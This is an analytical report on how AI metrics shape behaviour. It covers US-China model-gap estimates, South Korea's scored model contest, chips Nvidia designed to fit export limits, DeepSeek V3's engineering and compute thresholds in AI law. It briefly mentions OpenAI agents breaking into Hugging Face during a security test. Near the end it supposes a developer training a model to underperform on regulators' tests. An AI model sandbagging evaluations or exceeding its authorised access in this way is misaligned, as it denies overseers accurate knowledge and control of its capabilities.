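The gap between American and Chinese models has shrunk quickly in estimates by Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, then fell to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. China Daily reports that it was about 3 percent by October, after the release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Artificial Analysis, whose index covers a broad mix of tests, has also placed models from Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot close to the frontier. But on FrontierCode 2.0, later in October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored less than half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Mixed indices like those from Bloomberg Intelligence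 and Artificial Analysis probably reflect everyday use fairly well but the hardest work poorly.

### Rankings and estimates in China

China has its own leaderboards. The Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence runs FlagEval, and SuperCLUE ranks models on Chinese-language tasks. These leaderboards do not always rank Chinese models first; SuperCLUE's annual report for 2024 put OpenAI's o1 at the top in a test given in Chinese.

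When China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, wrote about the gap in October, it cited Bloomberg Intelligence, Stanford and Artificial Analysis, but no Chinese leaderboard and none of CAISI's estimates. The paper's international readers probably find foreign sources more convincing, especially those from the United States, the country said to be losing its lead. In the article, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University estimated the lag at two to three months, far below CAISI's figures. The article also acknowledged China's weaknesses. Yu Xiaohui, the former head of a government research academy, said Chinese models were weaker at demanding reasoning and at using tools. CAISI's hacking and software tests measure much the same skills.

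The paper also counted use, the measure favoured in China's AI Plus plan. Over 30 days, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed about 85 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many companies, more than any other model there. Most people who use ChatGPT or Claude do not go through OpenRouter, so this figure reflects the choices of price-conscious developers more than the whole market. CAISI's count of downloads gave the opposite result, so each side can cite a measure of use that favours it. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5 percent as many downloads as OpenAI's open model had at the same age.

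### Have labs changed course?

If these comparisons affected AI labs as the *U.S. News* ranking affected law schools, developers should have begun to work on what CAISI measures. Z.ai is the most promising case. When CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent on ExploitBench on 8 July, it pointed out that Z.ai had published no hacking scores for the model. In mid-August Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 with hacking as a main selling point. It reported 54.4 percent on ExploitBench and 84.5 percent on CyberGym, another hacking test, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai considered the model so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks of safety work.

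The order of events is consistent with Z.ai responding to the report, but five weeks is very little time to change a model's training, so Z.ai had probably been working on these skills before July. It had commercial reasons to do so, since Anthropic had shown in the spring how many vulnerabilities a model could find in other people's software, and Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 with several Chinese security companies. The launch figures also suggest that Z.ai was measuring itself against Anthropic's Mythos 5 rather than CAISI's table. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher on CyberGym than the 83.8 percent Mythos 5 had scored at its debut.

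A lab that took its direction from CAISI would more likely work on PortBench-style programming or abstract puzzles, where the May report had found large gaps. GLM-5.2 came out six weeks after that report and did no better on PortBench than DeepSeek V4, though that was again too little time for a fair test. There is no public sign that DeepSeek or Moonshot changed course because of CAISI either, and no American lab is known to have done so to protect its country's lead. Labs have stronger reasons to watch each other and their customers than to watch a government table that does not determine their revenue or access to computing power.

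## How South Korea awards computing power by score

In South Korea, an AI company's access to computing power can depend on a government score. In June 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT launched a contest, called Dokpamo, to build a home-grown foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model that other companies can adapt. Officials want the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that officials also set a target of at least 95 percent of the performance of the leading foreign models.

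### Rounds, prizes and points

According to *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), fifteen consortia applied to the contest. In August 2025 the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. It planned to judge them about every six months and drop one team each time until two were left, moving the eliminated teams' resources to those remaining. The state provides chips, data and money for recruiting researchers from abroad, with a total budget of about $350 million.

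In the second round, each team could use 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips. The three remaining teams now get about 1,000 each, and the state pays roughly 40 billion won in rent for each team. This support is worth far more to a start-up than to a conglomerate like LG. Motif Technologies, which joined the contest in 2026, has fewer than 30 employees and had raised only $17 million from investors, while the computing for its latest model cost about $15 million.

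Each round is scored out of 100. Benchmarks are worth up to 40 points, a panel of ten outside experts awards up to 35, and people who try out the models award up to 25. LG won the first round in January 2026 with 90.2 points: 33.6 for benchmarks, 31.6 from the experts and the full 25 from the users. The five teams averaged 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*.

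Ten of the benchmark points came from tests that compared each model with a foreign one its developers had chosen as a target. LG and Upstage both got full marks on these. At the briefing, Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that some teams had matched or beaten their targets, although a gap to the very best models remained. In August the ministry measured progress toward the same goal on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, where 95 percent meant a score above 57 and the best Korean model had 47 (Money Today's *Second round of the extended match*). How close South Korea seemed to its goal therefore depended heavily on which foreign models officials compared its models with.

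### What "independent" meant

Naver scored high enough to reach the second round. Digital Today reports that it finished in the top four, ahead of NC AI, but the ministry removed it because its model was not independent. Naver had added encoders, separate networks that turn pictures or sound into numbers a language model can process. It took them from Qwen, a family of models made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and left their weights (the numbers learned in training) unchanged.

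The ministry's original notice, quoted by Digital Today, defined an independent model as one that a Korean developer designs and pretrains itself, as opposed to a fine-tuned foreign model. Read strictly, this definition covers encoders too, but it does not mention add-on components, and the ministry objected only to those. According to Kan and colleagues, the ministry settled the question after the teams had submitted their models, deciding that teams could use foreign designs but had to train every component themselves from fresh weights.

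In Inven Global's briefing transcript, *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Ryu replied that Naver had not asked about the encoders beforehand and that many of the expert judges had also seen them as a weakness. The first standards had evidently left room for doubt, and he promised more specific ones for later rounds, with marks that would depend on how much of the training a team had done itself.

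Officials who spell out a rule only after seeing the entries can use it to choose the winners, though there is no sign that they did so here. The decision left the contest one team short, and the ministry had to hold an extra competition to fill the place, which Motif won. Naver accepted the ruling and did not reapply. Still, independence overrode the entire 100-point score, even though it had no fixed share of those points beyond whatever weight the experts gave it in their marks.

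### How a 16-point lead became 4 points

For the second round, the ministry replaced the international tests with the Intelligence Index, which was worth 25 points. The other 15 benchmark points came from tests of Korean language, safety and reliability by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a government body. Motif's model scored 47 on the index, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. But Motif had the lowest total, 65.8, and the ministry eliminated it on 18 August.

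Motif accepted the result, then objected nine days later. That evening the ministry published the total scores, which it had withheld until then: 70.6 for SK Telecom, 69.9 for Upstage and 69.0 for LG.

A criterion's nominal weight is the most points it can give. Its effective weight is how far it actually moves the competitors apart, and the two can differ widely. If a criterion is worth w points and a raw score of M earns all of them, two teams with raw scores a and b end up

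w × (a − b) / M

points apart. The ministry gave the index a w of 25 and an M of 100. As Han and Kim (2026), in *Second Round of Dokpamo*, pointed out, this turned Motif's 16-point lead over LG into 4 points. No model anywhere was close to 100. The best in the world had 63 at the time, which would have earned less than 16 of the 25 points.

User ratings also had a nominal weight of 25, but first and last place were 5.0 points apart. The experts' marks, nominally worth 35, spread the teams by only 2.4 points, according to Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026). The published figures are enough to calculate how Motif compared with the average of its three rivals, apart from small rounding differences:

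| Criterion | Maximum | Motif | Average of the other three | Motif's lead or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 25 | 11.9 | 8.6 | +3.3 |
| NIA benchmark | 15 | 12.7 | 13.2 | −0.5 |
| Experts | 35 | 27.1 | 29.4 | −2.3 |
| Users | 25 | 14.1 | 18.7 | −4.6 |
| Total | 100 | 65.8 | 69.8 | −4.0 |

The outcome depended on M, the index score that earns the full 25 points. The next table changes only M and keeps all the other marks the same. It uses Motif's more exact index score of 47.4, reported by Yoo Sun-hee (2026) in *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'*.

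| Index score that earns 25 points | Motif | Upstage | SK Telecom | LG | Last place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (the ministry's rule) | 65.8 | 69.9 | 70.6 | 69.0 | Motif |
| 63 (the world's best model) | 72.8 | 75.3 | 75.7 | 73.6 | Motif |
| 57 (the project's 95 percent goal) | 74.7 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 74.8 | Too close to call |
| 47.4 (the contest's best model) | 79.0 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 77.6 | LG |

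If the best model in the contest had received all 25 points, Motif would have finished roughly level with the average of the others, and LG would have been eliminated. At the project's own target of 57, Motif and LG are so close that rounding in the published scores could decide their order. Both results assume that the teams would have built the same models under a different rule. That is doubtful, because a larger reward for the index would have given all of them more reason to train for it.

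Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, defended the ministry's scaling in a newspaper column. He argued that nobody knows quite what a difference of several points on the index means in practice, so shrinking the differences was a sensible correction. He also warned that if the index alone had decided the contest, every team would have worked only on raising its index score, and South Korea would have spent public money on climbing a San Francisco company's leaderboard.

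The warning about the leaderboard is a good reason to limit the index's share of the points. But the argument for shrinking the differences applies at least as strongly to the users' ratings and the ten experts' written marks, which nobody shrank. Lee himself considered ten experts a small sample. If the ministry wanted the index to count for less, it could have openly given it 10 points instead of advertising 25.

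There is little evidence that officials chose the scale to hurt Motif, and poor design explains the result better than favouritism does. Lee says the ministry announced the points scheme in advance, and an employee of a rival company told ZDNet Korea that all four teams had helped set the criteria over several meetings. Han and Kim, however, questioned whether the ministry had explained the conversion formula well enough to the companies.

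### The argument over usability

The ministry's main defence was that it wanted models that Korean companies and the public would use, and had never set out to find the one with the highest test score. In Seo Hyo-bin (2026), *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"*, the official Kim Kyung-man explains that the ministry therefore raised the maximum experts could award for practical use from 10 to 15 points, and that it had agreed the change with the companies and announced it beforehand. The Intelligence Index tests models only in English. Motif's weakness also appeared in test results as well as in people's opinions, since it came last on the NIA benchmark, though by a small margin.

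Critics also objected to the judging. The user panel had 49 people who use AI professionally, whose ratings were worth 15 points, and 185 members of the public, whose ratings were worth 10. They all knew which company had made each model. Kan and colleagues complained that outsiders didn't know what tasks the users had tried or what they were supposed to look for. The experts graded criteria such as "future plans" and "ecosystem impact", which probably favour large companies with many partners.

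Better-known companies may have benefited from their names, but the scores are only modest evidence of this. Users gave SK Telecom 19.1 points and LG 18.9, but Upstage, a start-up, got 18.1, while Motif, another start-up, got 14.1. Upstage is better known than Motif and has brought its model to Daum, a large Korean web portal, so name recognition could still explain part of the gap between them, and a blind test would have shown how much.

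The ministry at first refused to say which company had led each category, saying that the differences were very small and that publishing them could harm the companies. That was a weak reason to hide scores that decided who received public resources. Whether to name the judges is a harder question. An employee at one competitor said that an expert whose name became public could not serve again, and South Korea has few to choose from.

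### How the teams adapted

Around July 2026, during the second round, the American data company AfterQuery offered several teams data and methods for raising their scores on particular benchmarks. It later announced that it had been the "sole data partner" for Motif's model and listed high scores on several tests. Two of these tests, τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench 2.1, were part of the Intelligence Index at the time.

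Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, told iNews24 that AfterQuery sells many kinds of tasks for training AI agents and that a generally useful model needs such data. He attributed the higher scores to the model becoming a better agent. He may be right, but Motif did not publish scores from before and after the training, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement carries over to other work.

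The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate, and the company found no evidence that the model had systematically memorised questions or been fitted too closely to the tests. But Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers, not its training data. Its check might catch memorised questions, but is much less likely to catch practice on tasks that only resemble the test, which Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt studied. Training too narrowly for the index could explain Motif's low marks on the Korean tests and from users, but so could being a very small company with little time to polish its product.

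The other teams made changes that fit the remaining criteria. Upstage connected its model to Daum and worked with the Korean chip designer FuriosaAI, and the experts praised both steps. SK Telecom and LG built larger models. LG's co-head of research, Lim Woo-hyung, said the company had to grow its model to compete with foreign labs, even if this made its progress since the first round look modest (Ahn Se-jun and Seo Hyo-bin (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지*). All of these steps also make commercial sense, and no company has said it took them to earn points.

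The companies' views on the scoring closely follow their results. Motif, which had scored higher on the index than any of the surviving companies, complained that the benchmarks counted for too little. A representative of one survivor said that benchmarks should count for less, because a fairly small model could raise its score by concentrating on particular tests (Seo Hyo-bin (2026), *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토*). An employee at another company in the contest was more cautious, warning that reducing the weight of benchmarks would give more weight to the experts, whose standards nobody outside the panel understood.

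### Decisions since August

On 10 September the agency running the contest rejected Motif's objection. The agency reportedly gave no reasons in its notice, and the ministry said it would explain them to the company separately (ZDNet Korea). Motif had already said it would not take part in the third round, whatever the result.

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, called the evaluation system "lagging behind global standards", and Korean media reported that the ministry might cancel the last round. In October the ministry confirmed that the round would go ahead and finish in mid-February 2027. The two winners will keep receiving support in a fourth stage, according to Lee Na-yeon (2026), *독파모 끝까지 간다*. The ministry calls its criteria a "moving target" because AI changes so quickly, but once it settles the criteria for this round, it wants all teams to confirm in writing that they understand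 them.

The ministry and the three remaining teams have also discussed hiding the names of companies and models from the user panel. Officials objected that users could identify a model by asking it. Some of the teams answered that this was no reason to tell users at the start. By 3 November the ministry had not decided, though one person in the industry said it was leaning towards a blind test (Kim Dong-won (2026), *독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토*).

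The government is planning a separate project called Frontier AI. It intends to invest about 4.7 trillion won, roughly 40 times what it is paying to rent chips for the third round, and wants private investors to match it. Ryu said competing on equal terms with the richest American companies was unrealistic and named China's best open models as the standard to aim for (Ahn Se-jun (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것"*). Companies from outside the contest can apply. The ministry hopes to choose whom to fund as early as February, but in October it had not yet settled the criteria.

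## Numerical thresholds in AI law and chip export rules

South Korea's ministry can rewrite its criteria before each round and discuss them with the companies it judges. A law has to cover companies that legislators have never met and models nobody has built yet, so lawmakers often settle for a single number. An exporter needs a licence if a chip is faster than a set limit, or a developer takes on safety duties once it has used a set amount of computing power to train a model. Companies can work out in advance whether the rule will apply to them, and officials can check against a data sheet, without arguing about whether a chip is "advanced" or a model "dangerous". A fixed number also protects officials from charges of favouritism, which is much of the reason cost-benefit analysis appealed to the US Army's engineers.

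Products just above and just below a threshold are almost identical, but the law treats them very differently. A company whose product is slightly over the limit can therefore gain a lot from a small change, and the easiest change is usually to reduce only what the rule measures. Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI labs use, has done this several times.

### The 2022 limits and Nvidia's A800 and H800

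In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, began to require a licence for sending the most powerful AI chips to China. It planned to refuse most applications, because it believed China was using such chips to design weapons and monitor its citizens. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence if it met both of these conditions:

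- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, adding up both directions;
- its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processed, came to 4,800 or more.

A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers is exactly at the second threshold, as is one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The bureau used the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, so a chip's legal status depended on a figure written for customers.

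The condition on data links made sense because labs train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by slowing the links. Its A100 chip had a processing score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. In November 2022 Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but links of 400. In March 2023 it followed with the H800, a Chinese version of its best chip, the H100. The H800 had slower links than the H100, but its processing score was still more than three times the limit.

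### Performance density and the H20

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that some chips its limits did not cover were "nearly comparable" for training AI models. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore dropped link speed as a criterion, as the National Law Review noted, and kept the processing score under the name "total processing performance" (TPP). The bureau also defined the score more exactly, because exporters had complained that the old instructions allowed several ways of calculating it.

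The bureau added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and an area of 814 square millimetres. If it were cut into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below 4,800. But each would have the same density as the whole chip, about 19.4, and would need a licence for that reason.

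The bureau set two levels of control for chips used in data centres:

| Level | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 4,800 or more | any |
| Stricter | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lighter | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lighter | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

At the lighter level, a seller could notify the bureau and wait 25 days for objections instead of applying for a licence.

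Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below both of the lighter level's thresholds. Nvidia kept the H100's fast links, which the rules no longer counted, and gave the H20 faster memory than the H100 had. Memory speed matters a great deal when a finished model answers users, because the chip must reread the model's weights from memory for every few tokens it produces. The H20 was therefore much closer to the H100 in that kind of work than in TPP. The bureau had also exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 if the maker neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card had a TPP of about 5,300, and in December 2023 the company released a Chinese version, the 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

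| Chip | TPP | Links (GB/s) | Density | 2022 limits | 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | over | over |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | under | over |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | over | over |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | under | over |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | under | under |

Nvidia sold the chips legally and openly as products for the Chinese market, and a government that publishes an exact limit tells companies what they may sell. The 2022 limits were poorly designed for restricting training, as the A800 and H800 show. The 2023 limits had more mixed results, since they allowed the H20 but denied China most of the H100's processing speed.

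### From single chips to whole data centres

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 and any chip that matched its memory speed or link speed. The bureau had dropped link speed as a criterion 18 months earlier. That summer the government changed its mind and agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip with the H100's processing speed and faster memory.

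In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security formally changed how it reviews applications to send such chips to China, which it had previously presumed it would refuse. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau judges each application on its merits if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. According to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, their TPPs are 15,832 and 20,800. In 2022 Nvidia had designed a chip to fit the limit, but this time officials appear to have set the limit just above chips they had already decided to allow.

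The January rule also makes it harder to design another chip like the H20. A chip qualifies only if American customers could already buy it when the bureau published the rule, and the exporter must explain any change to its specifications since launch. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, so the bureau no longer relies on the maker's stated specifications. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number of units its maker has sold for use in the United States.

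Meeting these conditions only gets an exporter's application considered, so much now depends on the officials who decide. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, had pressured staff to speed up approvals, according to three people with knowledge of the matter. The report is weak evidence about any particular licence, but it describes the kind of pressure that a fixed numerical threshold is supposed to prevent.

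Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against this in November. Morrison Foerster's legal guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in, or with a parent company in, China or certain other countries. This equals about 758 H200s. The bureau adds together the computing power of data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting one system between two buildings. The bureau also began to require licences for most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand,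 citing the risk that buyers there would pass them on.

The rule took effect on 19 November, too recently for anyone to know how companies will respond. The law firm has already advised operators with several sites to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

### How DeepSeek worked around slow links

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes in detail how DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. V3 has 671 billion parameters, or weights, but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and a routing program sends each token to eight of them. This saves a lot of calculation, but the experts are on different chips in different servers, so the chips have to exchange data. DeepSeek found that, without countermeasures, they would have spent about as much time doing this as calculating.

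Each server held eight H800s. According to the report, data moved between chips in the same server at about 160 gigabytes per second and between servers at 50, so the internal links were 3.2 times as fast. DeepSeek limited each token to experts in at most four servers. A token crossed the slower network once per server, then moved over the internal links to the chips that held its experts. The faster internal links let a token reach an average of 3.2 experts in a server in the time it took to arrive there, so V3 could have used up to 13 experts per token instead of eight without adding communication time.

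The engineers also wrote a schedule, called DualPipe, in which a chip processes one batch of text while exchanging data for another. They set aside 20 of the H800's 132 processing units for communication and wrote low-level instructions to keep both kinds of link busy. Before sending a token's data to an expert, they compressed it from the usual 16-bit numbers to 8-bit ones.

DeepSeek's engineers also avoided tensor parallelism in training. This common method splits the calculation of a single layer between several chips, which need very fast links to combine their results in every layer. A later paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), attributes the decision to the H800's limited links, which Nvidia had slowed to comply with American export rules that used link speed as a criterion. This is unusually direct evidence that a regulator's metric changed what a lab optimized.

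### Did export controls make DeepSeek efficient?

The V3 papers only partly support the argument, which many people made after DeepSeek's models became famous in January 2025, that export controls had backfired by forcing Chinese labs to become efficient. Much of the engineering dealt with the network between servers, which Nvidia had not slowed down. Labs with H100s commonly used networks of the same speed, so DualPipe and the four-server limit would have been useful to them too. The export rule lowered the speed inside each server. With an H100's links, the ratio of that speed to the network's would have been about 7 instead of 3.2, and DeepSeek might have placed its experts differently or used tensor parallelism.

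V3's largest savings came from using few parameters per token, and DeepSeek had been building such models since the beginning of 2024. Google had published similar designs years earlier, when it had no shortage of chips. Computing power is expensive everywhere, so every lab has a reason to save it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that V3's low cost roughly continued an existing trend. He was also arguing for stricter export controls, but Anthropic's training figures from 2026 support his claim about the trend, since Anthropic made large gains in efficiency with unrestricted access to American chips.

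The H800 was also a poor test of scarcity, because it processed data as fast as an H100 and Nvidia could sell it in China for about seven months. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek might have trained a larger and better model without the controls. There is good evidence that the controls influenced how V3's engineers handled communication between chips, but only weak evidence that they made Chinese labs more efficient overall.

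### How three laws count training compute

Chip rules limit what a company can buy, while other laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which developers have safety duties. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which no publicly known model had reached. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but American states kept the threshold. The European Union set its own threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations.

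| Law | Threshold | What counts | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10²⁵ | all work to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and making synthetic data | notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
| California's SB 53 | more than 10²⁶ | the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes | publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days; with revenue above $500 million, also publish a safety framework |
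| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | more than 10²⁶ | much the same as California, after amendments | with revenue above $500 million, publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |

A lab may use a large model to write millions of worked examples (synthetic data) and then train a smaller model on them. The EU counts the computing power used to write the examples, but California's definition does not mention it. A developer could therefore shift computing power from training to data preparation and stay below California's threshold with an equally capable model. No lab is known to have done this to avoid the law, but Nvidia openly designed chips to fit the export limits.

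Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate its training compute:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For every token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. It needs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with experts uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only those count. V3 used 37 billion and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

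6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek reported that everything after pretraining took less than 5 percent of the chip time. The share spent after pretraining has since grown at many labs, so the formula now badly underestimates the training compute of some models.

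The November export rule restricts much smaller projects than the state safety laws cover. Pretraining V3 took 2.664 million H800 hours. A company renting the equivalent of 758 H800s, the most that a data centre can provide to Chinese customers without the new licence, would need nearly five months to repeat it. At the same efficiency, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 12 years. A Chinese company could, however, rent from several unconnected data centres.

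### Most Claude models are below the line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including models that had advanced the state of the art, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some used considerably fewer. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the research. Labs usually keep these figures secret, and he acknowledged that publishing them would reduce Anthropic's competitive advantage.

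The figures apparently include the stages of training after pretraining, which is roughly what California counts. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that McCandlish clarified this online. But "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to that post that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

Under SB 53, a model below the threshold is not a "frontier model", so its developer does not have to publish a report when releasing it. The law also defines critical incidents in terms of frontier models. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold is still a "frontier developer", but its duties mostly concern models above the threshold. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but a less careful company with equally efficient methods could release a model as capable as most of this year's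 Claude models and have no duties under the California law.

McCandlish cited the attack on Hugging Face as an example of what a rule based only on the 10²⁶ threshold had missed. In July, OpenAI agents in a security test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI keeps its training figures secret, as labs usually do, and McCandlish said he had no access to competitors' data, so outsiders can't easily check his example.

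The disclosure also affects proposals for international agreements to slow AI development. Several rely on inspectors watching the largest groups of chips, and backslashN argued that dangerous models may soon need too few chips for inspectors to notice. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing power the most dangerous abilities require. He guessed that new methods in 2026 had made training about three times as efficient. A model that once needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations would then need 10²⁶, and a still better model would need more. His numbers are only estimates, but they show that each time efficiency triples, a developer can stay below a fixed threshold while training a model that would previously have needed three times as much computing power.

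Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further on the same day: he thinks a developer might keep up with the best models indefinitely without a single training run above 10²⁶, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Labs need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but counting only the computing power used in one model's training run leaves out much of that work.

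Anthropic had supported SB 53 and called its 10²⁶ threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Saying so also promotes the company. But Anthropic discloses its own low figures and is asking for a rule that would cover more of its models, whereas Nvidia used the details of the export rules to keep selling.

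### Compute as a first filter, and the alternatives

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, gives the standard defence of these thresholds. Developers know roughly how much computing power a training run will need before they start, so a law can apply before a dangerous model exists. The number is easy to calculate, and a regulator can compare it with bills for chips and electricity. The thresholds also exempt small companies, which can't afford very large runs. Heim and Koessler recommended using compute only as a first filter for choosing which models deserve a closer look, not to decide how dangerous a model is or what its developer must do about it.

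McCandlish's disclosure suggests that 10²⁶ operations is too high a threshold for a filter, though it doesn't refute this defence. If the threshold is meant only to trigger further checks, missing a dangerous model could do much more harm than including some harmless ones. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations with V3's methods would cost about $160 million, and one of 10²⁵ about $16 million. Many companies can afford $16 million, so a lower threshold would make it more important to exempt small developers in some other way.

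Lower thresholds don't solve every problem. Sara Hooker, then head of research at Cohere's non-profit lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. A model can also perform much better when given more computing time per answer, which training compute does not include.

California and New York already combine compute with revenue. Revenue is easy to audit and hard to hide, and a large company is unlikely to give up sales to avoid writing a safety report. But it is a poor measure of a model's abilities. A well-funded start-up with no products could train a very powerful system, and a lab that gives its models away may earn almost nothing. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a related approach that would cover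 companies that spend enough on AI research and development. The spending counted would include the experiments that Kaplan mentioned, and more efficient training would not by itself exempt a company. The proposal's main weakness is that accountants have some freedom in deciding what to call research, especially at a company like Google or Meta with many other businesses.

Tested capability is closest to what lawmakers care about, and McCandlish wants regulators to consider it, along with how much AI is speeding up research. If a model can break into a well-defended company network, the number of operations used to train it hardly matters. But a regulator can test a model only after somebody has trained it, and as with any benchmark, the score depends partly on how the evaluator runs the test. A legal threshold would also give developers a reason to score low, when they usually want high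 benchmark scores. A developer could train a model to do badly on the regulator's tasks, much as Nvidia slowed the A800's links. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested using pretraining loss for limits that labs would set for themselves. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own figures and several objections.

The EU's law comes closest to using compute as a filter. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, but the developer can argue that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria that include its test results and number of users. These provisions make the exact number less important but give officials more to argue about. The Commission can also change the threshold, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. In California,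 the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can change it.

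## The dispute over a yardstick for slowing AI development

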